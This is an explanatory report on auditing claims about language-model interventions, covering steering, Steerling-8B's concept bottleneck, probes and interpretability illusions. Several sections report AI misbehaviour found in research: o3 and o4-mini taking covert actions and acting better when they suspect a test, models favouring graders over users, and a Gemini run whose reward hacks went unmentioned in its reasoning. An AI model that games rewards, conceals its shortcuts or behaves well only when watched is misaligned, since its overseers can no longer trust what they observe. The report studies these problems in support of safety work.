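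Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer what they call a partial rebuttal. They suspected that sparse autoencoders had done badly because of poor labels. They matched features to tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, instead of having a language model describe each feature. They kept the 50 best matches that also seemed likely to affect the output, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature, where *AxBench* had used one for all. Steering then came close to the benchmark's results for low-rank adapters, but still did worse than prompting.

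Their result shows that good features exist and that labels matter. It is weaker evidence about any particular concept a customer needs, because their procedure could discard features that looked unpromising. A bank that needs to suppress "ethnicity" can't substitute an unrelated concept that steers better.

Jørgensen and Hansen also argue that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That objection is reasonable for someone studying how models represent concepts, but it matters little to an auditor, because the customer can use a prompt regardless of why it works.

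A better objection is that *AxBench* measures whether a method can add a topic to a reply, while a safety intervention usually has to remove something, sometimes while a user is trying to get it back. Wu and colleagues list jailbreaks, inputs written to get round a model's restrictions, among the known weaknesses of both prompting and fine-tuning. Steering might do relatively better under attack, but their benchmark doesn't test this. Its ranking is a good reason to compare Vendor A's edit with a prompt, but it doesn't reliably predict which will do better.

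### From 80% to 29% on Steerling-8B

In March 2026, the AI company Guide Labs published a result that resembles the comparison between the two vendors. Its model Steerling-8B has about 8 billion weights and makes predictions through a layer of labelled concepts. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that controlling those concepts cut harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, "exceeding the effect of finetuning on 10,000 labeled examples".

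The company used two methods. One suppresses the concepts active during a harmful reply. The other copies the pattern of concepts from a chosen reply, such as "I cannot help with that", and imposes it on a harmful prompt. The test prompts came from WildGuard, a safety dataset, and covered weapons and explosives, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation. The company compared Steerling-8B with no intervention, Steerling-8B with concept control, and a LLaMA-8B model it had fine-tuned on the 10,000 examples.

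The post omits several things an auditor would need, and Guide Labs' longer technical paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, supplies few of them. The paper's table of contents lists no test of harmful outputs, and its steering test measures whether the model can bring a chosen concept into its text.

| What an auditor needs | Blog post | Steering test in the technical paper |
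|---|---|---|
| Number of test items | Not stated | 72 concepts |
| Intervals | None | None |
| Judge | Not named | Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct, which scored the presence of the concept and the quality of the writing |
| Fine-tuned version of the same model | No, a different model | No |
| Prompt as an alternative | No | Yes |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Not stated | Not measured |

The fall from 80% to 29% is too large to be a fluke, unless the test was tiny or the judge was much worse at spotting harm in steered text. The number of prompts is missing, but the confidence interval around 29% would be far below 80% with either 100 prompts (about 21% to 38%) or 1,000 (about 26% to 32%).

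The claim about fine-tuning is much weaker. Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B under concept control with a fine-tuned LLaMA-8B, so the difference could come from the model or the method. LLaMA-8B may have produced more or fewer harmful replies than Steerling-8B before fine-tuning, but the post doesn't give its starting rate, and it shows the rate after fine-tuning only in a chart. Guide Labs also describes the result inconsistently, writing in one place that fine-tuning needs thousands of examples to match concept control and in another that concept control exceeds fine-tuning. The right test would be to fine-tune Steerling-8B on the 10,000 examples and run it on the same prompts.

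It is also unclear which intervention produced the 29% reduction. The list of conditions combines suppression with copying a reply's concepts, but the chart's caption attributes the reduction to "both concept steering approaches". A customer who switched on only one of them wouldn't know how large a reduction to expect.

The most serious omission is that the evaluation includes no harmless prompts. Imposing the concepts of "I cannot help with that" on every input would stop many useful replies as well as many harmful ones. If the company applied the edit only to prompts it already knew were harmful, a deployed system would need a way to recognise such prompts, and its mistakes would affect the result. The post does not describe a way to do this. Guide Labs does call this an initial evaluation and says it has only begun to test the approach's reliability.

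In the technical paper, Guide Labs compared steering with a practical alternative, putting the concept's name and description in the same model's prompt. Steering expressed the concept more strongly, scoring 1.07 out of 2 against 0.91 for prompting, but produced worse writing, scoring 0.97 against 1.59. Prompting had the higher harmonic mean of the two averages, at 1.156 against 1.020.

Further training, which included practice at responding to steering, raised the steering score to 1.148. That nearly equals the prompt's score, but the prompt was tested on the model before the extra training. In a shorter experiment, extra training without steering practice raised the steering score to 1.088, so the extra training may well have helped prompting too. The company should have retested the prompt on the newer model.

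The order of averaging affects these scores. Guide Labs averaged each score over all outputs before taking the harmonic mean. If one output scores 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and another scores 0 and 2, both averages are 1 and so is the harmonic mean, even though neither output was good. Taking the harmonic mean for each output first, then averaging, gives 0. Guide Labs also reports this stricter figure for steering, but not for prompting. The stricter method lowers the original model's steering score from 1.020 to 0.843.

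An auditor could accept a claim that concept control greatly reduced harmful replies to one set of harmful prompts, if the company supplied the data behind it. The evidence in the post doesn't support the claim that concept control works better than fine-tuning.

### Models that recognise tests

Testing the same model before and after an intervention isn't enough if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. This problem complicated a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines a scheming AI as one that "covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend".

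*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports the results of an intervention in which OpenAI trained its o3 and o4-mini models to reason about written rules against covert action before acting. Because scheming is hard to observe directly, the researchers counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They used 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, and chose tasks that were very different from those in training.

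The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. This test is in some ways better than the one on Steerling-8B, because it compares each model with its own earlier version and uses situations that the training didn't cover.

But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. The researchers found that awareness of being tested made covert actions less common, while unawareness made them more common. They concluded that they couldn't rule out that the improvement came partly from the models recognising the tests.

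A made-up calculation shows how much this could matter. If the trained model recognised 90% of the tests and never misbehaved in those, all of its covert actions came from the other 10%. An overall rate of 0.4% would then be 4% when the model didn't suspect a test. That might still be an improvement on the original model, but it is ten times the reported figure and may be closer to what users would encounter.

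More tests of the same kind would narrow the interval around 0.4% but wouldn't move the estimate closer to 4%. The auditor can instead report results separately for runs in which the model mentions a test and runs in which it doesn't, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. More realistic inputs also help. For the lending assistant, the auditor can take real applications and change only the details that suggest ethnicity, because invented applications may have suspiciously round incomes or addresses that don't exist. The assistant should also see each application on its own, not alongside its paired version.

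Another option is to observe the model during real work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, partly to check whether models try to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. Apollo also mentions joint work with OpenAI which found that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over a user's instructions as reinforcement learning goes on, so good behaviour under grading is weaker evidence about such models.

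### A penalty that hid the behaviour

o3 and o4-mini sometimes wrote that they were being tested, which let researchers study test recognition in these models. A training run at Google shows that an intervention can reduce a model's reporting of a behaviour more than the behaviour itself.

The behaviour in question was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score during training through a shortcut its developers didn't intend, such as writing code that passes the given tests without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. It gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

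Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives detailed figures for the run, which was small and didn't contribute to any model that Google released. Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that tend to accompany reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

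Suppose a stretch of training began with 100 hacks, about 11 of them silent. If hacks increased by the same 26% as the telltale features, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent and 80 mentioned. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled. This is approximate because the telltale features aren't a direct count of hacks.

For comparison, Google also did a similar run in which the penalty could no longer affect the model's reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway as the model found more shortcuts.

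An auditor who only searched the model's reasoning for words about hacking would have recorded a 61% improvement, even though the model's solutions showed the problem getting worse. Similarly, if Vendor B's corrective examples included written reasons that never mentioned ethnicity, the lending assistant might learn to stop mentioning ethnicity in its reasons while still using it in its recommendations. Testing with matched pairs would still catch this, because the auditor scores only the recommendations.

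## Testing whether the named concept does the work

Matched pairs can show that the lending assistant treats ethnic groups more equally than before, but not why. Vendor A says this is because its edit removed information about ethnicity. To check this, an auditor has to read and change the activations, then compare the results with those of changes unrelated to ethnicity.

### Reading the concept with a probe

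A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about an input from a model's activations. To build one for ethnicity, the auditor runs labelled applications through the assistant, records the activations at one layer, and fits a weighted sum:

probe score = weight₁ × activation₁ + weight₂ × activation₂ + … + constant

A high score predicts one group and a low score the other. The auditor has to test the probe on applications it wasn't fitted to, because a sum with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred answers exactly and still fail on new ones.

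If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information correlated with ethnicity, but the model may not use it. The assistant might represent an applicant's name only to repeat it in a letter, and a probe could predict ethnicity from that representation. Guide Labs cites studies in which probes detected features that the model never used, and others in which probes recovered information from randomised data.

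In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a large gap between what a probe could read from a model's activations and what the model did. They tested the open model Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model flagged only 65 of these (45%), but a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982.

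It's less clear that the probe was detecting danger. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that only recognised doctors' writing would have had an AUC of about 0.83, so writing style could account for much of the 0.982, though not all of it. Vendor A's pass mark guards against this kind of mistake by requiring the direction to separate applicants by ethnicity even when their neighbourhoods match.

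A failed probe is weak evidence too, since the information may be in another layer or in a form that a weighted sum can't read. Clear separation between two sets of activations doesn't mean that steering will work, either. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the two sets were and how well steering worked.

### Removing and adding the concept

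The next test is ablation, which removes the concept to see whether the behaviour disappears. If removing Vendor A's direction cuts the approval gap from 6 points to 0.5, the gap depended on something the edit changed. But an assistant that refers everyone also has no approval gap, so the auditor must also check that the edit didn't break the model.

The auditor should then train a new probe on the edited activations. The old probe may fail only because it relied on the direction that Vendor A neutralised, while other directions still carry the same information. If the new probe predicts ethnicity with 85% accuracy, the edit did not remove the information, even though the gap closed.

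If the gap remains after ablation, the direction may be wrong, or the model may reach the same recommendation another way, and ablation alone can't show which.

The auditor can also add the concept and see whether the behaviour appears. If pushing applications' activations towards one group's average lowers their approval rate, the direction can influence recommendations. But a strong push can produce activations that no real application would, so the direction may not influence recommendations in normal use. Tripathy and Buckmann's test has this problem because they pushed by up to 40 times the average difference between groups. A push no larger than that difference would give better evidence.

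The format of the answers can also affect the result. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with random vectors of the same length. The average standardised effect was 4.94 with the original answer encoding, but about zero when the encoding was reversed. If Vendor A computed its direction from questions where B always meant "refer", the direction might partly represent the letter B. The auditor should swap the letters and repeat the test.

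### Strength and control directions

If a direction represents the named concept, a stronger push along it should have a larger effect, up to a point, and a push the other way should have the opposite effect. An effect that appears only at extreme strengths is more likely to come from damage to the model. But a steady increase isn't proof, because damage also grows with strength.

The auditor therefore needs to know how much steering a model in a random direction changes the result. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an open model, OLMo, towards and away from social events in stories, and used one random direction as a control. At a strength of 16, the random direction lowered the measure of social events by 6.6 percentage points. Compared with that control, adding the chosen direction raised the measure by 23.7 points, and subtracting it lowered the measure by 17.8 points.

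Compared with no steering, those changes are about +17 and −24 points. Someone who skipped the control would have overstated the suppression, since a random push accounts for more than a quarter of the 24 points. Vendor A's edit is also meant to suppress something, so its effect could be overstated in the same way.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used three kinds of control:

- random directions of the same length, to allow for the size of the push
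- directions computed from the same examples with their labels shuffled, to allow for the examples and the procedure
- directions that disrupt answers to unrelated prompts by the same amount, to allow for general damage

Across 109 settings, the real directions had an average effect of 0.124 on the study's scale (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144), while all three controls had effects near zero. This is good evidence that the effect depended on the direction, although according to the study, the direction may not be the model's only representation of the behaviour.

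The number of controls also matters. A direction no better than random has a 1 in 21 chance of beating all the controls in a test with 20 random directions, but only a 1 in 101 chance in a test with 100, the number Vendor A's pass mark uses.

To test whether Vendor A's label is right, the auditor needs a control close to the claimed concept. Even 100 random directions aren't enough, because removing a neighbourhood direction would probably also close more of the 6-point gap than removing any of them. The auditor can compute one direction from applicants of different ethnicity in the same neighbourhoods and another from applicants of the same ethnicity in different neighbourhoods, then remove each in turn. If removing the neighbourhood direction closes 5 points of the gap and removing the ethnicity direction closes only 1, Vendor A's explanation is probably wrong.

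### Building the concepts in

These tests look for a concept in a model that nobody trained to contain it. Guide Labs instead trained Steerling-8B from the start to use labelled concepts. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

One AI model wrote tags for 44 million passages of text, and Guide Labs grouped the tags into about 33,600 topics. Guide Labs also added about 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 related to alignment. A second model then applied the labels to the training text, and Steerling-8B learned to predict the labels while learning to predict words.

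The labels feed a concept bottleneck, a layer that makes a model's output pass through labelled concepts. Just before Steerling-8B scores the possible tokens, it has a list of 4,096 numbers called the hidden state. The bottleneck splits this list into three parts:

hidden state = known part + discovered part + residual

The model computes the known part from the 33,732 labelled concepts. Each concept has an embedding, which is a list of numbers fixed by training, and an activation between 0 and 1 that changes with the text. The model multiplies each embedding by its activation and adds up the results. To keep explanations short, the final version uses at most 32 known concepts at a time.

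The discovered part works the same way, but its 101,196 concepts had no labels during training. Up to 128 can be active at once. According to *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs named them after training, based on the tokens they promote most. One responds to British spelling and another to broken text encoding. On the company's own measure of coherence, the discovered concepts mostly scored 0.20–0.30, compared with 0.35–0.45 for known concepts.

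The residual is whatever remains. Since the last step of the model only multiplies and adds, each token's score splits up in the same way:

score of a token = known contributions + discovered contributions + residual contribution

contribution of a concept = activation × match between its embedding and the token

With an activation of 0.5 and a match of 0.8, for example, a concept adds 0.4 to the score.

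*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design that had no residual, so every prediction had to go through concepts. Guide Labs later found that leaving out the residual did lasting harm to small models' performance. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, levelled off at about 31% without the residual and 36% with it. The company kept the residual but randomly switched it off during training so that the model would rely on it less.

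Because the method keeps the residual, defined as whatever the concepts leave over, the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. The sum would be exact even if the concepts explained nothing. An audit therefore needs to test how much the concepts contribute and whether their labels are right.

### How much of each prediction the concepts carry

On text held back from training, the known and discovered concepts together accounted for 87.6% of the prediction and the residual accounted for 12.4%. Guide Labs gives no separate figures for known and discovered concepts in its main results. This is a serious gap for an auditor, because only the known concepts had labels before training, and the combined figure doesn't show whether they accounted for most of the prediction or little of it.

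The calculation also ignores plus and minus signs:

concept share = (|known| + |discovered|) / (|known| + |discovered| + |residual|)

Suppose the known concepts add 5 to a score, the discovered concepts subtract 4 and the residual adds 1, for a total of 2. The reported share for the known and discovered concepts together is 90%, yet removing the residual would halve the score. An auditor should ask for the signed contributions to important decisions, such as "approve" and "refer", as well as the average over ordinary text.

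*Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' announcement of the model's release, reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several standard benchmarks. A lending decision could still depend on the residual more than those benchmarks do.

### The five conditions

Guide Labs sets five conditions for calling a model inherently interpretable. They are useful for auditing any mechanism claim, because each can fail separately.

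| Condition | What it requires | Evidence for Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concept is part of the calculation that produces the output | True by design |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an edit before anyone runs it | Exact when the edit changes only a concept's activation in the bottleneck |
| Validity | Training prepared the model for that kind of edit | Poor at first; the company then added training on steering |
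| Interpretation | The description says accurately what the concept represents | People rated a sample of labels 3.98 out of 5; an AI judge rated the finished model's concepts 3.77 out of 5 |
| Coverage | The concepts account for a stated share of the prediction, and the developer reports the rest | 87.6%, known and discovered together |

Neither the human study nor the AI judge shows that a concept in Steerling-8B responds only to what its label names. In the human study, eight people rated labels for 34 concepts without knowing who or what had written them. They rated the AI-written labels above the human-written ones, which averaged 3.50. But they judged how well each label fitted words from the passages that carried it, so the study tested the labelling system rather than Steerling-8B. The AI judge tested the finished model by checking whether the tokens each concept promotes match its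 label. This check could catch a "sport" concept that promotes cooking words, but not one that promotes sporting words and also responds to the writer's gender.

The company describes inherent interpretability as a guarantee about particular kinds of explanation, and doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model.

### When the sum is right and the label is wrong

Suppose a vendor built the lending assistant in the same way, and its score for "refer" on one application broke down like this:

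| Part | Contribution to "refer" |
|---|---|
| Income | 1.2 |
| Postcode | 0.4 |
| Ethnicity | 0.4 |
| Residual | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.3 |

The explanation predicts that suppressing ethnicity will lower the score to 1.9. The auditor sets its activation to zero, leaves everything else alone, and gets exactly 1.9. (The software has to hold the residual at 0.3. If it recalculated the residual as whatever was left over, it would put the missing 0.4 straight back.)

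Although agreement is perfect, the postcode concept may still carry information about ethnicity. If the concept represents only the postcode, its label is correct, but the bank is using a proxy for ethnicity because people of different ethnicities tend to live in different places. If the "postcode" activation also responds to something else, such as the applicant's name, the label is wrong because of concept leakage.

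The auditor can test whether the postcode concept represents only the postcode by changing the name but nothing else, including the address, and measuring the concept's contribution. If the contribution falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the concept represents more than the postcode.

Another test is to overwrite the model's concept activations with the correct values. If the concepts match their labels, this should make predictions better, or at least no worse. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that one existing model became less accurate, because the correct values erased extra information in its concept activations.

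*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model gains beyond what the true concepts could support. For example, if the best possible predictor using true incomes and postcodes is right 80% of the time, and a model whose only labeled concepts are those two is right 85% of the time, the extra 5 points come from information other than income and postcode. This measure wouldn't work for Steerling-8B, which can legitimately gain accuracy from discovered concepts and the residual.

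Leakage isn't always harmful. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage can keep a model accurate when its list of concepts is incomplete, and that people can still edit such a model if the information about each concept stays in one place. This is a reasonable defence of leakage in a model that identifies birds, but not in a lender's model, where the leaked information may be what the lender promised not to use.

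### From one score to a whole answer

Predicting one score exactly isn't enough to predict the recommendation. Suppose suppressing ethnicity lowers the score for "refer" from 2.3 to 1.9, while "approve" scores 2.0. If ethnicity contributes nothing to "approve", the recommendation changes to "approve". But if ethnicity also contributes 0.4 to "approve", that score falls to 1.6 and the assistant still refers the applicant.

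An edit's effect on longer answers is harder to predict. If the assistant writes a note for the human officer, each word depends on the words before it, and the model recalculates every concept at each token. Suppressing ethnicity might change the first sentence from a remark about the applicant's background to one about their address, which might then raise the postcode concept's contribution from 0.4 to 0.7 in the next sentence. The sum would be exact for every token, but nobody could have used the sum for the first sentence to predict the second. To find out how the edit affects whole notes, the auditor has to generate them with and without it.

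The exact prediction also applies to a simpler edit than the one Guide Labs uses for steering. To amplify a concept, the company adds the concept's direction to the hidden state at several layers before the bottleneck, and the layers in between transform it in ways that simple addition can't predict. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) draws the same distinction when it compares Steerling-8B with other interpretable models, for which it changes only the concept activations.

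To suppress a concept, the company pushes the hidden state away from the concept and also lowers the scores of tokens that the concept promotes. It leaves the scores of other tokens unchanged because plain subtraction of a concept for publishing made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoint" more likely.

### Training a model to look interpretable

One forum poster objected to the use of concept labels in training the model, *Steerling-8B*, calling it an obvious example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the signals that people use to inspect it. The worry is that the model learns to produce the right signals while doing its actual computation elsewhere, and so only appears interpretable. The poster was sceptical but asked interpretability researchers for their views. Google's Gemini 4 Argon safety report describes something similar in a training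 run. After a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached that model's written reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts less, but its solutions showed more signs of them.

Steerling-8B's architecture partly addresses the post's objection that the concepts might have no causal effect on the output. Each concept's contribution is added into the score, so removing it changes the score by that amount. A probe attached to an ordinary model doesn't guarantee such an effect.

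The known concepts could still switch on in line with their labels while the discovered concepts and the residual contribute most to the model's output. Guide Labs tries to prevent this with a penalty for overlap between the known concepts and the other two parts. But the penalty detects only linear overlap, and it doesn't apply between one known concept and another. In the lending example, it wouldn't stop "postcode" and "ethnicity" from carrying the same information. *The Standard Interpretable Model* argues more broadly that the design of such models doesn't determine what their concepts mean. Training only encourages the concepts to match their labels.

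During training, the company also replaced some of the model's predicted activations with the correct ones to limit how much extra information the predictions could hide. It phased this out over the last 150 billion tokens. That was sensible because a deployed model has no correct labels to use, but it also removed a safeguard against leakage.

Guide Labs' model at first responded poorly to steering, and roughly a third of concepts never activated at any strength. The company therefore added four short training phases in which it injected a concept and rewarded the model for activating that concept and for using words associated with its label. This improved steering and made the controls more useful. But it also weakened steering as evidence of how the model uses a concept when nobody is steering it, because the company had trained the model to pass that kind of test.

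### An outside test of Steerling-8B

*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports Guide Labs' own test of adding concepts. Across 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, an AI judge's score for the concept's presence rose from 0.015 to 0.783 out of 2, while the score for writing quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371. Adding the concepts clearly affected what the model wrote about, but the results include no comparison with random directions.

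Basu and colleagues included a random control and tested decisions rather than topics. Using the same patient cases, they picked the 20 concepts most associated with recognising each type of hazard and set them to five levels between 0 and 1. Before these changes, Steerling-8B caught 47 of 132 hazards in the cases doctors had written.

| Edit | Newly caught | Newly missed | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
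| None | – | – | 47 |
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 | 25 | 39 |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 | 29 | 44 |

The difference between hazard concepts and random ones was well within the range expected by chance (p = 0.84). Setting the hazard concepts to 0 also gave the best result of the five levels. If those concepts had been helping the model recognise danger, increasing them should have worked better than setting them to 0.

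This is the strongest published evidence against assuming that a relevant-looking concept controls a decision, but it has several weaknesses. Steerling-8B was a base model, not trained to follow instructions, and was poor at the task to begin with. Basu and colleagues chose concepts by their statistical association with correct answers, not by their labels. They describe the concepts as medical, although only about 8% of the library concerns medicine. They report turning off random sampling for some Qwen tests but not for the Steerling-8B tests, so some of the changed answers may be due to chance. Other concepts, or Guide Labs' stronger form of steering, might have done better.

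Harmful replies fell from 80% to 29%, but this doesn't show that changing a named concept caused the fall, because one of the two methods used copied a refusal's whole pattern of concepts instead. A better test would suppress one harm-related concept, chosen in advance by its label, and compare the result with that of suppressing many random concepts that are equally active.

### What can be shown about fine-tuning

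Vendor B named no concept for the auditor to test, but the auditor can still run the old and new models on the same inputs and compare their activations. Researchers call this model diffing.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on a narrow subject leaves readable traces in the difference between the original and finetuned models' activations. For Vendor B, the auditor could run both models on text unrelated to lending, subtract the average activations, and see which tokens the difference promotes. Words about loans and applicants would support Vendor B's account of its training data, but they wouldn't explain why the approval gap closed. Comparing Vendor B's model with one trained on 10,000 neutral loan examples would help separate the effect of the corrections from the effect of training on loan examples in general.

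The crosscoder, a more elaborate tool related to the sparse autoencoder, learns one set of features from both models' activations at once. A feature that matters only in the new model may be something the training added. The method can miss small changes, because most of what it learns to reproduce is the same in both models. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) makes this argument about planted behaviours, where the auditor wants to find the change itself. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) introduces a version for narrow fine-tuning, because existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to recover the few features that matter.

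A feature that differs between the models may have no effect on behaviour. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) therefore used steering to test the features that seemed relevant to differences in behaviour. An auditor should also test such features by steering, with the same controls as for Vendor A's direction.

Suppose information about ethnicity lowered one group's approval rate by 6 points in the old model, and Vendor B's training closed the gap. At least three different internal changes could have closed it, and the auditor can partly distinguish them with a probe and an ablation on the new model.

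| What the training did | New probe for ethnicity | Removing the ethnicity direction |
|---|---|---|
| Erased the information | Fails | Changes nothing |
| Left the information but stopped using it | Succeeds | Changes nothing |
| Added a counterweight elsewhere in the model | Succeeds | Opens a gap of about 6 points the other way |

Erasure is probably the least likely possibility. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* cites earlier research that found fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has. Tripathy and Buckmann's even-handed model also still held information about race. Training can do some of each, so real results may be less tidy than the table.

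Any explanation the auditor finds is the auditor's own, so it counts for or against Vendor B only if the vendor makes a claim about the model's internals in its sales material.

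## Interpretability findings that proved misleading

An interpretability illusion is a result that seems to show how a model works but would also appear if the explanation were false. A test of Vendor A's direction can produce an illusion that matches the vendor's prediction. Researchers have exposed several illusions, usually by adding a comparison that the first study left out, and an auditor can ask for the same comparisons.

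### Three early cases

A saliency map is meant to highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer. A map that traces a bird's outline can look like a good explanation of the answer "bird" even if it hardly depends on what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, and drew the maps again. With some popular methods, such as guided backpropagation, the maps hardly changed, although the networks could no longer recognise anything. Those methods were mostly picking out edges in the image. Maps made from plain gradients did change, so the result counted against particular methods rather than all saliency maps.

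The auditor can run the same control on the lending assistant by applying the vendor's explanation tool to a copy with random weights. If the tool still highlights income and missed payments, those results come from how people fill in loan applications rather than how the assistant judges them.

Another common practice is to name a neuron by what the sentences that activate it most have in common. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) showed that the same neuron in BERT, an early Google language model, could seem to stand for one thing in one dataset and something unrelated in another. For example, the 20 applications that most activate one of Vendor A's features might all come from one ethnic group, while in another bank's files the top 20 for that feature might all come from tenants. The auditor should therefore repeat the naming on data from a different source,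 and also look at applications that activate the feature weakly, since an edit will change those too.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman and colleagues trained models on tasks such as matching brackets, then simplified the models' internals, for example by keeping only the most important directions. The simplified versions agreed closely with the originals on familiar inputs but less closely on new kinds of input. In some cases the original handled the new inputs and the simplified version didn't, so anyone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated the model. A vendor that explains the lending assistant with a ten-factor scorecard should report how often the scorecard and the assistant agree on unusual applications as well as ordinary ones.

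### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

Language models can complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". To find where a model stores such a fact, researchers scramble the input until the model no longer answers "Paris", then restore the original activations one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings the answer back, that layer seems to store the fact and looks like the right place to change it.

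In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues tested whether evidence that a layer stores a fact predicts how well editing that layer will change the fact. They found that the strength of the evidence poorly predicted the edit's success. ROME, a method that changes a fact by adjusting one layer's weights, could succeed even in layers that supposedly didn't store the fact.

Locating facts in a model is still useful, because knowing where information passes through a model is different from knowing where a change is most effective. But if a vendor edits layer 12 and the gap closes, that doesn't show the bias was in layer 12. An auditor who reads such a claim should ask the vendor to try the same edit in several other layers. If it works equally well in layers where the vendor says the concept is absent, the vendor has no evidence about where the bias is located.

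### A direction the model was not using

Activation patching copies activations from a model's run on one input into its run on another. If the answer changes to match the first input, the copied activations seem to carry the relevant information. Researchers can also patch activations along only one direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this more precise version can mislead.

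Part of a model might hold just two numbers. The first is 1 when some feature is present and −1 when it is absent, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 for every real input. This part of the model therefore plays no role in the output for real inputs.

Now someone patches along the diagonal, the direction (1, 1), from an input with the feature into one without it. The patch replaces the sum of the two numbers and keeps the difference between them. The source (1, 0) has a sum of 1. The target (−1, 0) has a difference of −1, taking the first number minus the second. The only pair with a sum of 1 and a difference of −1 is (0, 1):

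(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The patch changes the second number from 0 to 1, so the output changes as if the feature had appeared. Patching either number alone would do nothing, because the model ignores the first and the second is 0 in both runs. Patching along the diagonal uses the variation in the first number to change the second, which opens a path that the model never uses on its own.

Makelov and colleagues call the first number's direction causally disconnected and the second's dormant. Real models have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, each feed-forward layer (a block that processes each token separately) computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on what the layer passes on.

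Makelov and colleagues found the problem in GPT-2 Small on a task with two names. Given a sentence in which Mary and John meet and John then hands something to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 tells the names apart and found that the feed-forward layer in the eighth block contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless trained a direction in that layer so that patching along it would make the model prefer the wrong name. They did the same in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its result, and tested both directions on new names and sentence patterns.

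| What they patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0% |
| The trained direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

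A fall of 100% means that the model no longer prefers either name. In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect vanished once they removed the part of the direction that can't influence the output. Patching the whole layer even made the model slightly more confident of the right name. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect. (No part of the residual stream is strictly disconnected, so there they removed the part that three components known to do the task don't read.)

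In the most persuasive check, the feed-forward layer's weights were replaced with random numbers. A direction could still be found there, and its effect was even stronger. Training can't have put the information about names into random weights.

The same mechanism may explain the puzzle about editing facts. In a larger version of GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues built patches that closely imitated ROME's edits across layers 20 to 35. Once they removed the disconnected part, every edit scored below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the model gives the new, false answer with certainty. They don't regard the edits as illusions, since an edit is supposed to change the model. But a successful edit doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

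### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the method that Makelov and colleagues used to train the directions. They argue that real representations will often include some disconnected part, because nothing forces a model's activations to vary only in ways that later layers use.

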